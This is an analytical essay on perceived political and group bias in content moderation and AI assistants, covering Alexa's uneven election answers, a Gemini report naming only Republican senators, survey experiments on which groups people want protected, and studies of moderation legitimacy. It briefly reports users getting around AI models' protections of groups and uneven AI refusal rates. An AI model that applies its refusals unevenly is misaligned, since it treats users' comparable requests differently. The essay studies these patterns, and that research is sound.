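The original video showed only what one device said on one occasion, but other users' results made a fluke unlikely. Because an override gives the same reply every time, the refusal about Trump would have been easy to reproduce. But Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* reports that the Echo Show, an Alexa speaker with a screen, gave answers that didn't favor either candidate as clearly. When asked why to vote for Harris, it said it didn't know who would win in Alaska.

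The video didn't show why the answers differed. Asking Alexa about Biden too would have helped. If the source is right, Alexa would also have refused to give reasons to vote for him, which doesn't fit a simple preference for Democrats. Even if the cause was innocent, this was an enforcement asymmetry, because for about six weeks Amazon enforced a neutral policy for one party's candidate and not for the other's. Amazon apologized at the briefing and admitted that it had fallen short of its own policy.

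Amazon blocked the Harris answers within two hours of the video going up. But another post, with nearly 3 million views, showed Alexa listing reasons not to vote for Trump, and workers had to block that answer separately. Amazon later added overrides for all candidates and a number of election questions, so the complaint led to equal restriction, as it had with Williams's video.

### Gemini and the Republican senators

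In March 2026, the author Wynton Hall said that Google's Gemini was biased against Republicans. He had asked Gemini Pro's "deep research" function, which searches for sources and writes a report, to identify senators whose statements violated its hate speech policies. Fox News reviewed a screen recording and reported that Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. Gemini listed Marsha Blackburn for describing transgender identity as a harmful cultural influence and for using "woke" as a slur, and Tom Cotton for cosponsoring a bill to exclude transgender students from sports.

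Google replied that Gemini's answers "aren't always perfect", that the company tests extensively for bias, and that surveys rank Gemini among the least biased models. Unlike Amazon's account, the reply doesn't explain the answer that prompted the complaint.

Gemini's answer has a visible fault, since Hall asked about statements and cosponsoring a bill isn't one. It's also fair to worry that Gemini treated a position in a live political debate as hate speech, when even Meta's policy lets users argue for excluding people from sports leagues by sex or gender.

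The absence of Democrats from Gemini's answer is weaker evidence of bias. The Alexa questions were a swap test, but Hall didn't give Gemini two comparable statements to judge. The result depends on what senators had said and what Gemini's searches found. As with Twitter's suspensions, an evenly applied rule could flag more Republicans if they broke it more often. Fox News contrasts the result with inflammatory remarks by two Democrats, but neither was a senator, so a correct answer to Hall's question couldn't have included them.

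A list of only Republicans could also arise by chance. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so three senators picked at random would all be Republicans about 14% of the time (53/100 × 52/99 × 51/98), and six would be about 2% of the time. But the names in one report aren't independent picks, because once Gemini had turned to statements about transgender people, it was likely to keep finding senators from the same party. The report is therefore closer to one observation than to several, however many names it contains, much like the hourly readings on TikTok.

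Hall's query therefore supports the claim that Gemini once gave a lopsided and partly wrong answer. Showing that it judges the parties differently would require repeatedly testing it with the same statements under Republican and Democratic names. Asking for Democratic and Republican offenders in separate, new conversations would also show whether Gemini had stopped searching too early when it produced the first report.

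A single accusation can still become an official-looking record. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. According to its machine-written summary, Gemini's outputs caused reputational harm. The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

In June 2026, the blogger That Privacy Guy made roughly the opposite complaint. *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* describes asking Gemini which person was the biggest threat to world peace and the global economy, and accuses Gemini of protecting Trump. Both users could be accurately describing what they saw.

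### How people exploit an uneven rule

People who know which targets a rule doesn't protect can attack those instead, as they could under Facebook's old subset rule. Khorramrouz and Levy found that users could get around AI models' protection of groups even when the models often refused requests targeting them. Attackers can also keep the same target and change the wording. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a paper on how users behave after a removal, lists coded language as something moderation can encourage.

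Another method is to report only the other side's posts. Suppose that supporters of party A and supporters of party B each post 100 insults that break a platform's rules. The platform reviews only posts that users report, and its moderators judge every report correctly. If A's supporters report 80 of the other side's insults and B's supporters report only 20, B's side loses 80 posts and A's loses 20. The moderators treated both sides fairly, but anyone who counts removals will probably conclude that they favor A. This matters more on a platform that depends heavily on reports, as Meta has for less severe violations since January 2025.

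It's hard to know how often users exploit unequal rules, because outsiders rarely see who reported a post. The closest evidence concerns copyright. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes YouTube creators who complain that others file "false" copyright claims to harass, censor or extort money from them. These accounts come from the targets of the claims, some of whom may be calling a valid claim false.

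Campaigners use inconsistencies to argue for changing the rules. The day after the Alexa video appeared, Graham (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Amazon's chief executive that many conservatives saw it as "exhibit A" of the industry's liberal bias. A letter from Senator Lummis's office raised users' reports that Google had tuned Gemini to create only "diverse" images of people, even in historical scenes. According to Fox News, Hall thinks conservatives should demand openness about training data and an end to government contracts for companies whose AI shows political bias.

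Such examples can also support a broader political story. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute studied YouTubers who cited hostile posts about white people as proof that society tolerates discrimination only against them. In the earlier of two periods, the YouTubers felt they had to prove this discrimination was real, while in the later one they treated it as obvious. Any large platform that makes millions of mistakes will provide a steady supply of examples, which is all such a campaign needs.

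### Complaints that support the platform

Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aspirational platform governance* that creators who accuse YouTube of bias end up legitimizing it as a judge of public speech. YouTube gives creators few formal ways to influence its policies, so they try to do so through their videos. The researchers analyzed 115 videos from a high-profile dispute about bias and racism in YouTube's moderation, along with the discussion around them. They found that some creators used "bias" to mean bias based on gender, race or geography, while others meant bias based on the type of video or the size of the channel.

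This disagreement makes the accusations hard for YouTube to answer, since helping small channels might do nothing for Black creators with large ones. But most accusations of bias accept, at least for the sake of argument, that YouTube is entitled to have the rule, because a creator who says it should have treated two videos alike is asking it to apply the rule properly.

Creators may also complain publicly because they have no good alternative to YouTube. Most of the creators in Reynolds and Hallinan's sample said they felt unable to leave because no other site offered the same reach. Creators who can't leave have to appeal to YouTube whether or not they think its authority is legitimate, so a public complaint is weak evidence that they do. It does suggest that they still think YouTube might respond.

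### Does unfair treatment make people break rules?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of Amazon's marketplace, which Gawer and Harracá summarize in *The Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Platform Governance*. They analyzed interviews with 46 sellers, service providers and employees, observed nine seller events and read 680 documents from 2012 to 2024. Sellers complained that Amazon could suspend them for a minor infraction while competitors got away with selling counterfeits, posting fake reviews or taking over other sellers' product listings.

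Gawer and Harracá describe how sellers who see cheats prosper lose trust in Amazon as an enforcer. Some then decide that breaking the rules is a fair defense against unfair competition, and their own cheating becomes an example for others. One seller compared it to a board game where "everyone's cheating" and you'd probably start cheating too. Some sellers only bent the rules, which they called "Grey Hat" tactics, and others broke them flagrantly ("Black Hat").

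The interviews are good evidence that people use inconsistent enforcement to excuse misconduct, but weaker evidence that it causes the misconduct. A seller who wanted to cheat anyway has good reason to blame Amazon afterward. The sellers also had a motive unrelated to fairness, since honest sellers lose money to rivals with fake reviews. Some sellers in the study complied fully, so a gap between Amazon's promises and its conduct evidently doesn't lead everyone to cheat.

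It's also unclear how well the finding transfers to speech. Someone who thinks a platform protects the other side's feelings more than their own doesn't lose sales by following the rules. They might post insults out of resentment or to make a point, but the Amazon study doesn't test this. The sellers complained that Amazon failed to enforce its rules, and people may react differently to a rule that openly protects one group more than another.

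People who run moderation systems also expect inconsistency to cause violations. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. A Google data scientist said that people break rules more when the rules are unclear. A Twitter data scientist said that slow, uneven enforcement makes breaking the rules look worth the risk, for example to a scammer who has three days to find a victim. An associate professor who also works as a moderator said that people who don't believe in a process will undermine it, however well it works.

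Only the last of these explanations involves a sense of unfairness. The confused user doesn't know the rule, and the scammer is weighing the odds. A scammer who expects to make $1,000 if the platform misses the scam, and to lose $200 if it catches it, will go ahead unless the platform catches more than five scams in six. Better detection would stop this scammer, but a fairer appeals process wouldn't. So if violations rise after a period of uneven enforcement, the platform can't tell from the increase alone whether users are resentful.

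The practitioners disagreed with the common company policy of keeping processes vague. One participant said that companies do this because they fear bad actors will game the processes, but that vague rules also leave ordinary users with different ideas of what the rules mean. A designer at a game company added that better detection often doesn't make people think the decisions are better, so companies have to work on both detection and how people see the decisions.

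These are professional opinions, not measurements. Blackwell, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, first approached existing contacts, and the participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated. They also met before Elon Musk bought Twitter and Meta made its 2025 changes, so they were describing companies that have since cut back moderation.

According to *Who, Why, and How*, research on moderation has focused on what users think of it and paid too little attention to how they behave after a removal. To test whether unfairness itself causes violations, a platform could take users whose posts it had removed and show a random subset of them that it had left up a comparable post about another group. It could then compare how often the two sets of users broke the rules over the following months. It would have to tell all of them exactly what the rule was and how likely it was to catch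 violations. Otherwise, any difference could come from users misunderstanding the rule or expecting not to be caught.

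## Does the public want equal protection for every group?

Users who accuse a platform of a double standard usually want it to treat comparable posts alike, but they may not be typical. The wider public might prefer rules that protect some groups more than others. Asking people directly is unreliable, because someone can endorse equality in general and still react more strongly to an insult about one group than to the same insult about another. Several research teams have therefore asked people to act as moderators and varied who the posts attacked.

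### Removing posts about four groups

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans what they would do with hateful posts if they ran a social media platform. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe a case by several attributes and pick the value of each one at random. The attributes here were:

- the target (Black, White, Jewish or Palestinian people)
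- the author's party
- the author's position (private citizen, elected official or college professor)
- the severity of the language, from criticism through incivility and dehumanization to incitement

These allow 144 combinations. Each participant judged four, saying whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account.

One participant might see a professor dehumanizing Jews and another an elected official criticizing White people. Comparing those two answers shows nothing, because too much differs between the cases. Across thousands of answers, though, the posts about each group have nearly the same mix of authors and severity, so a difference in removal rates measures the effect of the target. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

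AMCE(Black) = removal rate for posts about Black people − removal rate for posts about White people.

Participants removed 60.4% of posts about Black people, 58.6% of those about Jews, 54.8% of those about Palestinians and 54.6% of those about White people. Targeting Black people rather than White people therefore raised the removal rate by 5.8 percentage points. With about 3,357 decisions per group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 8 points, so the gap is probably real but not large. The 0.2-point gap between Palestinians and White people could easily be chance.

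An average gap can't show how many people apply unequal standards. A gap of 5.8 points would arise if 5.8% of participants would remove a post only when it was about Black people and everyone else applied the same standard to every group. It would also arise if 15% did that and 9.2% did the opposite.

Severity mattered more than which group was targeted. Participants chose to suspend or ban the account in at most 51% of decisions about any group, but in 64% to 85% of decisions about incitement, depending on the participant's party. The author's party and position made almost no difference.

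### What each party thinks the other wants

Republicans and Democrats both removed posts about Black people and Jews more readily than posts about White people, but only Democrats gave Palestinians the same priority. The parties disagreed much more about how much to remove than about which groups to protect. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 points more likely to act on most kinds of post, and 24.9 points more likely to remove dehumanizing ones. They were also more likely than Republicans to remove attacks on White people.

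Participants also predicted which attacks a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would remove. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on White people and greatly underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Jews, but were fairly accurate about Black and Palestinian targets.

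Some of this error may come from the question's wording. Solomon and colleagues counted people who lean toward a party as members of it, while "a typical Republican" may bring to mind someone more committed. Still, Facebook's researchers found something similar when they showed hateful posts to White conservatives in Southern states, whose views were much like other users'. An executive who expects half the country to object to protecting Black users may be relying on a stereotype.

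### Severity and political side

In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 people in Germany and the United States judged 20,976 invented posts that looked like real social media exchanges. The posts targeted women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right. They ranged from moderate discrimination, such as a call to ban Muslims from entering the country, to a statement that the group should be killed.

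Participants rated how hateful each post was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Extreme violence scored 42 points higher than moderate discrimination. Posts about Muslim immigrants scored 7 points higher than posts about conservatives, and posts about women scored 4 points higher. Severity also raised the share of participants who wanted the platform to act, by 34 percentage points for extreme insults and 55 for extreme violence.

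These target effects are an imperfect measure of support for protecting minorities. The posts never attacked men or Christians, so the study compares attacks on women or Muslim immigrants with attacks on a political camp, which people choose to join. The insults and threats used the same words for every target, but the researchers adapted the other statements for each target, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

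Participants disagreed even about severe language. Only about 60% thought that "Women should be punched in the face" was very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Americans wanted the platform to take no action on 47% of all posts, and Germans on 37%.

Participants favored their own political side, rating an attack as more hateful when they shared the target's ideology and not the sender's. The estimated difference between left- and right-leaning participants was 10 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 16. The effect was stronger in the United States and not statistically significant in Germany.

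Other American experiments found less favoritism. *Tolerance for the free speech of outgroup partisans*, with about 2,500 participants, found that support for free speech didn't depend on whether the speaker belonged to the participant's own party. The post author's party hardly mattered to Solomon's participants either. This may be because they judged attacks on racial and religious groups, where party appeared only as a label on the author. Munzert's posts included attacks on liberals and conservatives, so participants could see their own side as the victim.

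### Ten countries and a vaguely defined target

The largest of these experiments seems to show that which group is attacked hardly matters. For *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,475 people in six European countries, the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. Everyone read the same post, which called for punishing some people and described them as "filthy animals". The researchers changed only the introduction, which said that the post's author was attacking someone of a different ethnic group or skin color, gender, or sexual orientation.

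Support for removing the post or suspending the account was 74.2% when the attack was about ethnic group, 71.9% when it was about sexual orientation and 69.2% when it was about gender. Only the 5-point gap between ethnic group and gender was statistically significant. Americans were the least willing to remove the post overall (56.1%) and distinguished more sharply between the groups. About 48% wanted it removed when the attack was about gender, compared with about 60% for ethnic group and for sexual orientation.

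The study can't show whether people want equal protection for majorities and minorities, because it defined the target only as different from the attacker. "A different gender" covers a man attacking a woman and a woman attacking a man, and "a different skin color" covers attacks on White people and on Black people. Participants probably pictured a minority target in many cases, but the researchers didn't ask. The results suggest that people want similar protection for three characteristics on Meta's list, but they provide little evidence about how to treat different groups within one characteristic.

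Theocharis and colleagues conclude that how extreme the language is affects demand for moderation more than the target's identity does. That may well be true, but their experiment used one very severe post and no milder one, so it didn't test the effect of severity. A severe post may also hide differences between targets, since most people will want it removed whoever it attacks.

How people weighed free speech against harm predicted their answers. On a scale from a strong preference for free speech to a strong preference for protection, people near the protection end were more likely than those near the free speech end to want the post or account removed, by 11 points in Slovakia and about 30 in Sweden and the United States. Left–right ideology made a difference in most countries but not in Slovakia or South Africa.

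### Experiments that name the target

Three of the four researchers on that survey had earlier helped run American experiments with specific targets. In 2022, 5,130 participants read a post opposing LGBTQ people, billionaires, or a driver with Christian bumper stickers on a pickup truck. The post was civil in some versions and rude, intolerant or threatening in others.

When the post attacked LGBTQ people, 58.2% of participants wanted the platform to act, even if only by adding a warning label. The share was 36% for the Christian driver and 21.4% for billionaires. A threat to punch the target raised support for action by 41.9 points compared with civil opposition, and rude or intolerant language raised it by about 19 points.

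Only about 11% of people wanted to remove a rude or intolerant post about LGBTQ people, and half wanted the platform to leave up an intolerant post telling LGBTQ people they weren't welcome. For a threat against LGBTQ people, 25% chose removing the post and 27% chose suspending the account. For the same kind of threat against a Christian driver, about 8% chose removal and 6% chose suspension.

These figures are hard to compare with Solomon's. Solomon asked about removal separately, but participants in 2022 had to pick one response from a list, so anyone who chose a warning label couldn't also choose removal. Democrats, who generally want more moderation, were overrepresented among the 2022 participants. The researchers also ran a separate experiment for each target, and a threat against a pickup driver may sound more like road rage than hatred of Christians. The 22-point gap between LGBTQ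 people and the driver therefore reflects more than a preference for one group over the other.

### Professors, students and campus rules

The clearest support for unequal protection comes from American colleges. *Expression at the edge* (Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,065 students, run in June and July 2024 after that spring's protests over the war in Gaza.

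Researchers asked students whether they would support a campus ban on saying offensive things in public about one group, chosen at random. 29% supported a rule protecting White people. Support was 30 percentage points higher for a rule protecting transgender people, 33 points higher for Jews, 36 for Muslims and 38 for Black people.

Students read that a professor had said either that a group plays the victim to get special treatment or that the country would be a better place without that group. Support for suspending or firing the professor was 24 points higher after the harsher remark. Compared with remarks about White people, support was 33 points higher for remarks about Black people, 23 for Jews, 22 for Muslims and 13 for transgender people.

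When the speaker was a student, the only targets were Jews and Muslims, and support for suspending or expelling the student did not differ between the two groups. The severity of the remark had a very large effect. About 17% supported suspension or expulsion for calling the group disloyal to America, and 62% for calling it the root of all evil.

The researchers also asked directly whether the rules should consider the target's identity. They told respondents that offensive speech can do more harm to marginalized groups, but that special protections can lead to selective suppression of unpopular views. About 64% of students said the rules should consider identity, as did 52% of American adults in a later survey. Among students, 74% of Democrats agreed, while 62% of Republicans wanted rules that ignore identity.

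Students didn't always follow the principle they chose. Those who wanted identity ignored were 22 points more likely to punish a professor for a remark about Black people than for the same remark about White people. The difference was 11 points for remarks about Jews and close to zero for remarks about Muslims and transgender people. Among students who endorsed equal treatment, those on the left protected minorities more than White people, while those on the right were less willing to punish remarks about Muslims or transgender people than remarks about White people. People may therefore sincerely support the same rules for everyone and still apply them unequally.

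### How much inequality do people want?

The table compares the effect of the target with the effect of severity. Most figures are percentage points, but Munzert's are points on the hatefulness scale.

| Experiment | Targets compared | Effect of target | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues, removing posts | Black and White people | 6 | Over 25 (suspending accounts) |
| Munzert and colleagues, rating posts | Muslim immigrants and conservatives | 7 | 42 |
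| American experiments of 2022, any action | LGBTQ people and a Christian driver | 22 | 42 |
| Abramitzky and colleagues, punishing a professor | Black and White people | 33 | 24 |
| Abramitzky and colleagues, campus rule | Black and White people | 38 | Not varied |
| Theocharis and colleagues, removing a post | Ethnic group and gender | 5 | Not varied |

In the first three rows, people gave some groups more protection, but the severity of the language mattered much more. The professor experiment is the exception, partly because the effect of severity depends on how wide a range the researchers choose. Munzert's posts went as far as calls to kill people, while neither of the professor's remarks contained a threat. "They play the victim" is also a familiar insult about Black people and Jews but an odd thing to say about White people, so changing the target may also have changed how hostile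 the remark sounded.

Surveying students probably doesn't explain the difference, because effects were similar in size in the survey of adults. The type of decision may matter more. Firing a professor or adopting a rule for one group leads people to think about that group's place in an institution, while someone deciding whether to delete a post may focus on the words.

A gap between groups also doesn't mean that most people want an unequal rule. Solomon's participants chose to remove hateful posts about Black people 60.4% of the time and hateful posts about White people 54.6% of the time. If a platform had equal numbers of both kinds of post, removing all of them would match 57.5% of participants' decisions. Removing only the posts about Black people would match 52.9%, because a majority also wanted to remove the posts about White people.

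An unequal rule would match majority opinion only if a majority would remove a post about one group and a minority would remove the same post about the other. With a gap of 6 points, this could happen for moderate insults, where perhaps 53% would remove a post about Black people and 47% would remove the same post about White people. It wouldn't happen for mild criticism or death threats, where both figures are far from 50%.

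A campus rule that protected Black people but not White people would match about 69% of students' answers, compared with 48% for a rule protecting both and 52% for a rule protecting neither. But the students judged a rule for one group at a time and couldn't choose one that covered everyone. Some who opposed a rule protecting only White people might have accepted a general ban that included White people.

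None of these surveys asked about AI models, whose gaps can be much larger. GPT-4o's refusal rates differed by about 44 points between jokes in which White people mocked Black people and the reverse. Refusing to write a joke isn't the same as deleting a hateful post, so the public might accept a larger gap in AI refusals than the 6 points in Solomon's experiment, but these results don't show whether it would. Public support also doesn't settle whether an unequal rule is justified, which depends on reasons and evidence about harm.

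### How old the answers are

All the surveys of platform users predate Meta's changes of January 2025. Munzert's team collected responses between February and April 2019, before the George Floyd protests and before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Solomon's survey ran from December 8 to 22, 2023. The ten-country survey ran in October and November 2024, and when its first results came out in February 2025, the University of Oxford noted that X and Meta had relaxed their rules on discriminatory statements.

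Events can also change which groups people think need protection. Solomon's participants answered two months after the Hamas attack on Israel, and the campus study followed months of protest about the war. Yphtach Lelkes, one of the campus researchers, told Reissman in *What Makes College Students Support Disciplinary Action for Objectionable Speech?* that "at this moment" many students saw Jews and Muslims as minorities deserving similar protection. But not every event shifts opinion. The 2022 researchers got much the same result when they repeated their LGBTQ experiment with 1,200 people two weeks after Musk took over Twitter.

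Seeing more hateful posts could change what people want. Munzert's team asked half of its participants about free speech before they judged the posts and half afterward. Those who had already seen the posts were 8 points less likely to agree that people should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. Participants also rated later posts as less hateful than the first one they saw, but were more willing to delete them. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, so it's unclear whether months of looser moderation would make users demand more removals or get used to the posts.

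## What makes people accept or reject a moderation decision?

Whatever rules a platform writes, some people will disagree with many of its decisions. According to Tyler, they will still accept those decisions if they think the platform reached them fairly. A simpler explanation is that people accept the decisions they like and call the process unfair when they dislike the outcome.

Both explanations could be partly right, so what matters is the size of each effect. Write L for how legitimate a person considers a decision-maker, A for how much they agree with its decision, and P for the process (1 if it is the fairer of two, 0 if not). Then

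L = a + bA + cP + d(A × P).

Here b is the effect of agreement and c is the effect of process. A negative d would mean that a fairer process makes disagreement matter less.

### Agreeing with the decision

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) estimated all of these effects in one experiment, which is also the basis of the Stanford HAI brief on algorithms and legitimacy. The researchers collected 58 real Facebook posts that might break rules on incitement, hate speech or misinformation, and kept nine that sharply divided people in a pilot survey. Then 93 U.S. Facebook users each judged four decisions. The researchers randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left it up, and whether the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users.

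Participants rated five statements about the process from 1 to 5, for a total score between 5 and 25. The statements covered satisfaction with how the process had handled the decision, trust in the process, its impartiality, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide.

Each step on a five-point scale of agreement with the decision added 1.87 points to people's rating of the process, so those who fully agreed rated it about 7.5 points higher than those who fully disagreed. Replacing the algorithm with an expert panel added 1.81 points, or about one step of agreement. People would therefore rate an algorithm whose decision they fully agreed with more than 5 points higher than an expert panel whose decision they fully disagreed with. The estimated interaction between expert panels and agreement was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.25, so there's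 no sign that an expert panel made disagreement matter less.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how much agreement matters. One of the five statements asks about satisfaction with the decision, which is close to asking whether people liked it, although Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analyzed each statement separately. They also chose divisive posts and described each process only briefly. Nobody in the experiment got a hearing or an explanation, which are the main concerns of Tyler's theory.

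A preregistered experiment with TikTok users in Indonesia (304 people) and Pakistan (303) reached a similar conclusion. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* varied three things about decisions on morally, emotionally or politically charged content:

- who made the decision (an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or a civil society organization)
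- whether users could contest it
- whether it matched what the participant wanted

In both countries, participants saw a moderation decision as more legitimate when it matched their own preference, and this effect was the most consistent of the three factors. The other two had limited direct effects, with marginal benefits only in Indonesia.

The samples may have been too small to detect some effects of process. If each person judged one case, a comparison of two decision-makers in one country would involve about 76 people on each side. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

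### Who decides

Participants in Pan and colleagues' study rated expert panels 1.68 points more legitimate than juries of users, although the researchers had expected juries to seem more legitimate because they are more democratic. Expert panels also scored 1.02 points higher than contractors, but that gap could be chance (standard error 0.60). Many participants distrusted other users, and 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views. Some were skeptical of the experts too, and one asked "what are the experts experts in?" Independence from the platform mattered less than the researchers expected. Only 8% of the people who called the expert panel the most impartial process gave independence as a reason.

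In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested the makeup of panels with a much larger sample of 3,000 Americans, surveyed in July and August 2023. The survey asked about juries that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading", but didn't show participants any posts. Each participant rated 20 juries from 1 to 7 on nearly the same five statements, and the researchers averaged the answers.

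Before rating each jury, participants had to imagine that they disagreed with its decision. This follows the political scientist James Gibson, who regards an institution as legitimate if people think it is the right body to decide even when they dislike its decisions. The design can't measure the effect of agreeing with a decision, but it shows whether the process matters to people who disagree.

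The table shows average ratings calculated from the researchers' model. Except in the last three rows, the juries had three members, who did not discuss the content with each other.

| Who decides | Legitimacy (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as doctors for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of ordinary people | 3.61 |
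| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

People were no more accepting of moderation decisions made by the head of the company than of those made by a coin flip, which suggests they may not readily accept decisions like Mark Zuckerberg's in 2015 to leave up Trump's post about Muslims.

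Juries of ordinary people could be rated as highly as experts. A nationally representative jury scored 4.21 if its 30 members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning and discussed the content. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not raise it further. Republicans rated the best juries above experts who discussed the content, while Democrats rated the experts higher. But Republicans still preferred experts to a basic jury of three ordinary people.

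These ratings are all low, since 4 is the neutral answer and people who disagreed rated even the best panels only roughly neutral. The preference for experts may be specific to misinformation. A doctor knows more than most people about whether a medical claim is false, but it's less obvious who the expert is on whether a joke about Catholics should stay up.

Whether a person or a machine reviews a post may, by itself, hardly matter to people. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, told some people that a human would review the post they had reported, told others that an automated moderator would, and told the rest nothing. This made no significant difference to how consistent or transparent people thought the process was, or to whether they felt they could express their objections.

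In Indonesia and Pakistan, users who think nobody is accountable for moderation may not care much who makes a decision. Liu argues in *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford thesis on TikTok in both countries, that governments politicize moderation while TikTok presents it as apolitical, which leaves a gap in accountability.

### A chance to object

Tyler's list of what people look for in a procedure begins with a chance to give their side. Shim and Jhaver tested a small version of this in May 2024 with 2,936 Americans. Each participant picked one of seven rule-breaking posts and reported it through one of 54 reporting forms, which combined:

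- a menu of violations (none, simple or detailed)
- the platform's guidelines (absent, brief or with examples)
- a text box for explaining the problem (present or absent)
- the reviewer (unstated, human or automated)

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 forms. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7: whether the platform would review reports consistently regardless of who sent them, whether they could see how the review worked, and whether they could fully express their objections. These questions measure judgments about fair procedure, not legitimacy, and no one learned what happened to the post.

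Adding a text box to the reporting form raised people's ratings of their ability to object from 4.94 to 5.67. Including guidelines with examples raised transparency ratings from 5.15 to 5.44. The text box also made reporting feel slightly more demanding (3.86 against 3.66), but it didn't change how likely people said they were to use the form again.

None of the features made much difference to whether people expected consistent treatment. The average rating was between 5.48 and 5.61 out of 7 for every version of every feature, and none of the overall tests was significant. This result is the most relevant to unequal rules, because consistent treatment here meant that the platform would ignore the reporter's gender, age and account history. People may already assume that it will, since the ratings were fairly high. Or they may judge consistency by comparing decisions, which a better form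 can't help them do.

A right to appeal can backfire. In the experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan, perceived legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a decision that users could contest and that matched what they wanted. It dropped significantly when a contestable algorithmic decision went against them. In the equation, d was positive for contestable algorithmic decisions, so the fairer process made agreement matter more.

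The reason for this is unclear. Perhaps the offer of an appeal reminds disappointed users that the machine makes mistakes, while satisfied users see it as a harmless safeguard. Users may also doubt that appeals work, since appeals rarely worked for the Arab Facebook users in Magdy's study.

### When a removed user complains in public

Most people who judge a moderation decision aren't affected by it, and they often hear about it when the person it went against complains. In *Who Can Say What?*, Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such complaints on 1,586 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, surveyed in June 2020. Participants saw a hateful post about a local minority (Mexican immigrants, refugees or Brazilian immigrants, depending on the country) and a notice that a moderator had removed it. They then saw either no complaint or a complaint that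 the removal violated free speech or was political persecution. The post's author was a man in half of the versions and a woman in the other half.

Participants rated the removal's fairness, legitimacy and bias on scales from 1 to 7. Most approved of it, with average ratings of 5.6 for fairness and 5.4 for legitimacy. The free speech complaint lowered fairness ratings by only 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.46) and had no significant effect on legitimacy or bias. The persecution complaint had no significant effect on any of the three.

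Bystanders may think a moderator's decision is somewhat unfair and still see it as legitimate, meaning that they accept the moderator's right to make it. Something like this happened with the U.S. Supreme Court, whose public standing was not measurably lower after it decided the 2000 presidential election, according to research that Pan and colleagues cite.

The author's gender had no direct effect on any rating of the post's removal. Participants who saw the author as similar to themselves judged the removal more harshly. Weber and colleagues measured similarity rather than randomizing it, but the pattern held after they adjusted for whether participants agreed with the post.

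The persecution complaint is the closest these experiments came to an accusation of a double standard. Its failure suggests that an accusation alone persuades few bystanders, at least when the removed post is plainly hateful. But the complaint didn't cite a comparable post that the platform had left up, which is usually what makes such accusations convincing.

### Comparing the sizes

The experiments used different scales, so the table also gives each effect as a share of its scale's full range.

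| Experiment | Change | Measure | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | From full disagreement to full agreement with the decision | Legitimacy | +7.4 of 20 | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | From an algorithm to an expert panel | Legitimacy | +1.8 of 20 | 9% |
| Martel and colleagues | From an algorithm to domain experts, with everyone disagreeing | Legitimacy | +1.2 of 6 | 20% |
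| Shim and Jhaver | Adding a text box | Being able to object | +0.73 of 6 | 12% |
| Shim and Jhaver | Adding guidelines with examples | Transparency | +0.29 of 6 | 5% |
| Weber and colleagues | Adding a free speech complaint | Fairness | −0.29 of 6 | −5% |

Agreement has a larger effect than process, but the comparison somewhat favors agreement. Going from full disagreement to full agreement is the largest change possible, while replacing an algorithm with experts is a moderate change in process. The gap between algorithms and experts was also about twice as large, as a share of the scale, in the study by Martel and colleagues as in the one by Pan and colleagues. This may be because Martel and colleagues' participants compared many juries described in a grid, with no post to distract them.

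I think people mostly judge a decision-maker by whether it agrees with them, and that a better process raises their rating of it modestly whether it agrees or not. Platforms can still gain from improving their process, but less than Tyler's theory suggests. Participants gave all of these ratings within minutes, and none of the experiments checked whether people who rated a process highly went on to follow its rules.

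### Testing an unequal rule

None of these experiments randomized whether the rule itself treats groups unequally, so they provide only indirect evidence of how such a rule affects perceived legitimacy. The two explanations imply very different effects.

If people rate a moderation decision only by whether they agree with it, an unequal rule should lower ratings very little. In Solomon's survey, removing only the hateful posts about Black people would have matched participants' decisions 4.6 percentage points less often than removing those about White people too. Agreement adds at most about 7.4 points on Pan and colleagues' scale, so the unequal rule would lower the average rating by about 0.3 points out of 20 (0.046 × 7.4). If people also care about consistency, as Leventhal thought, the drop could be much larger.

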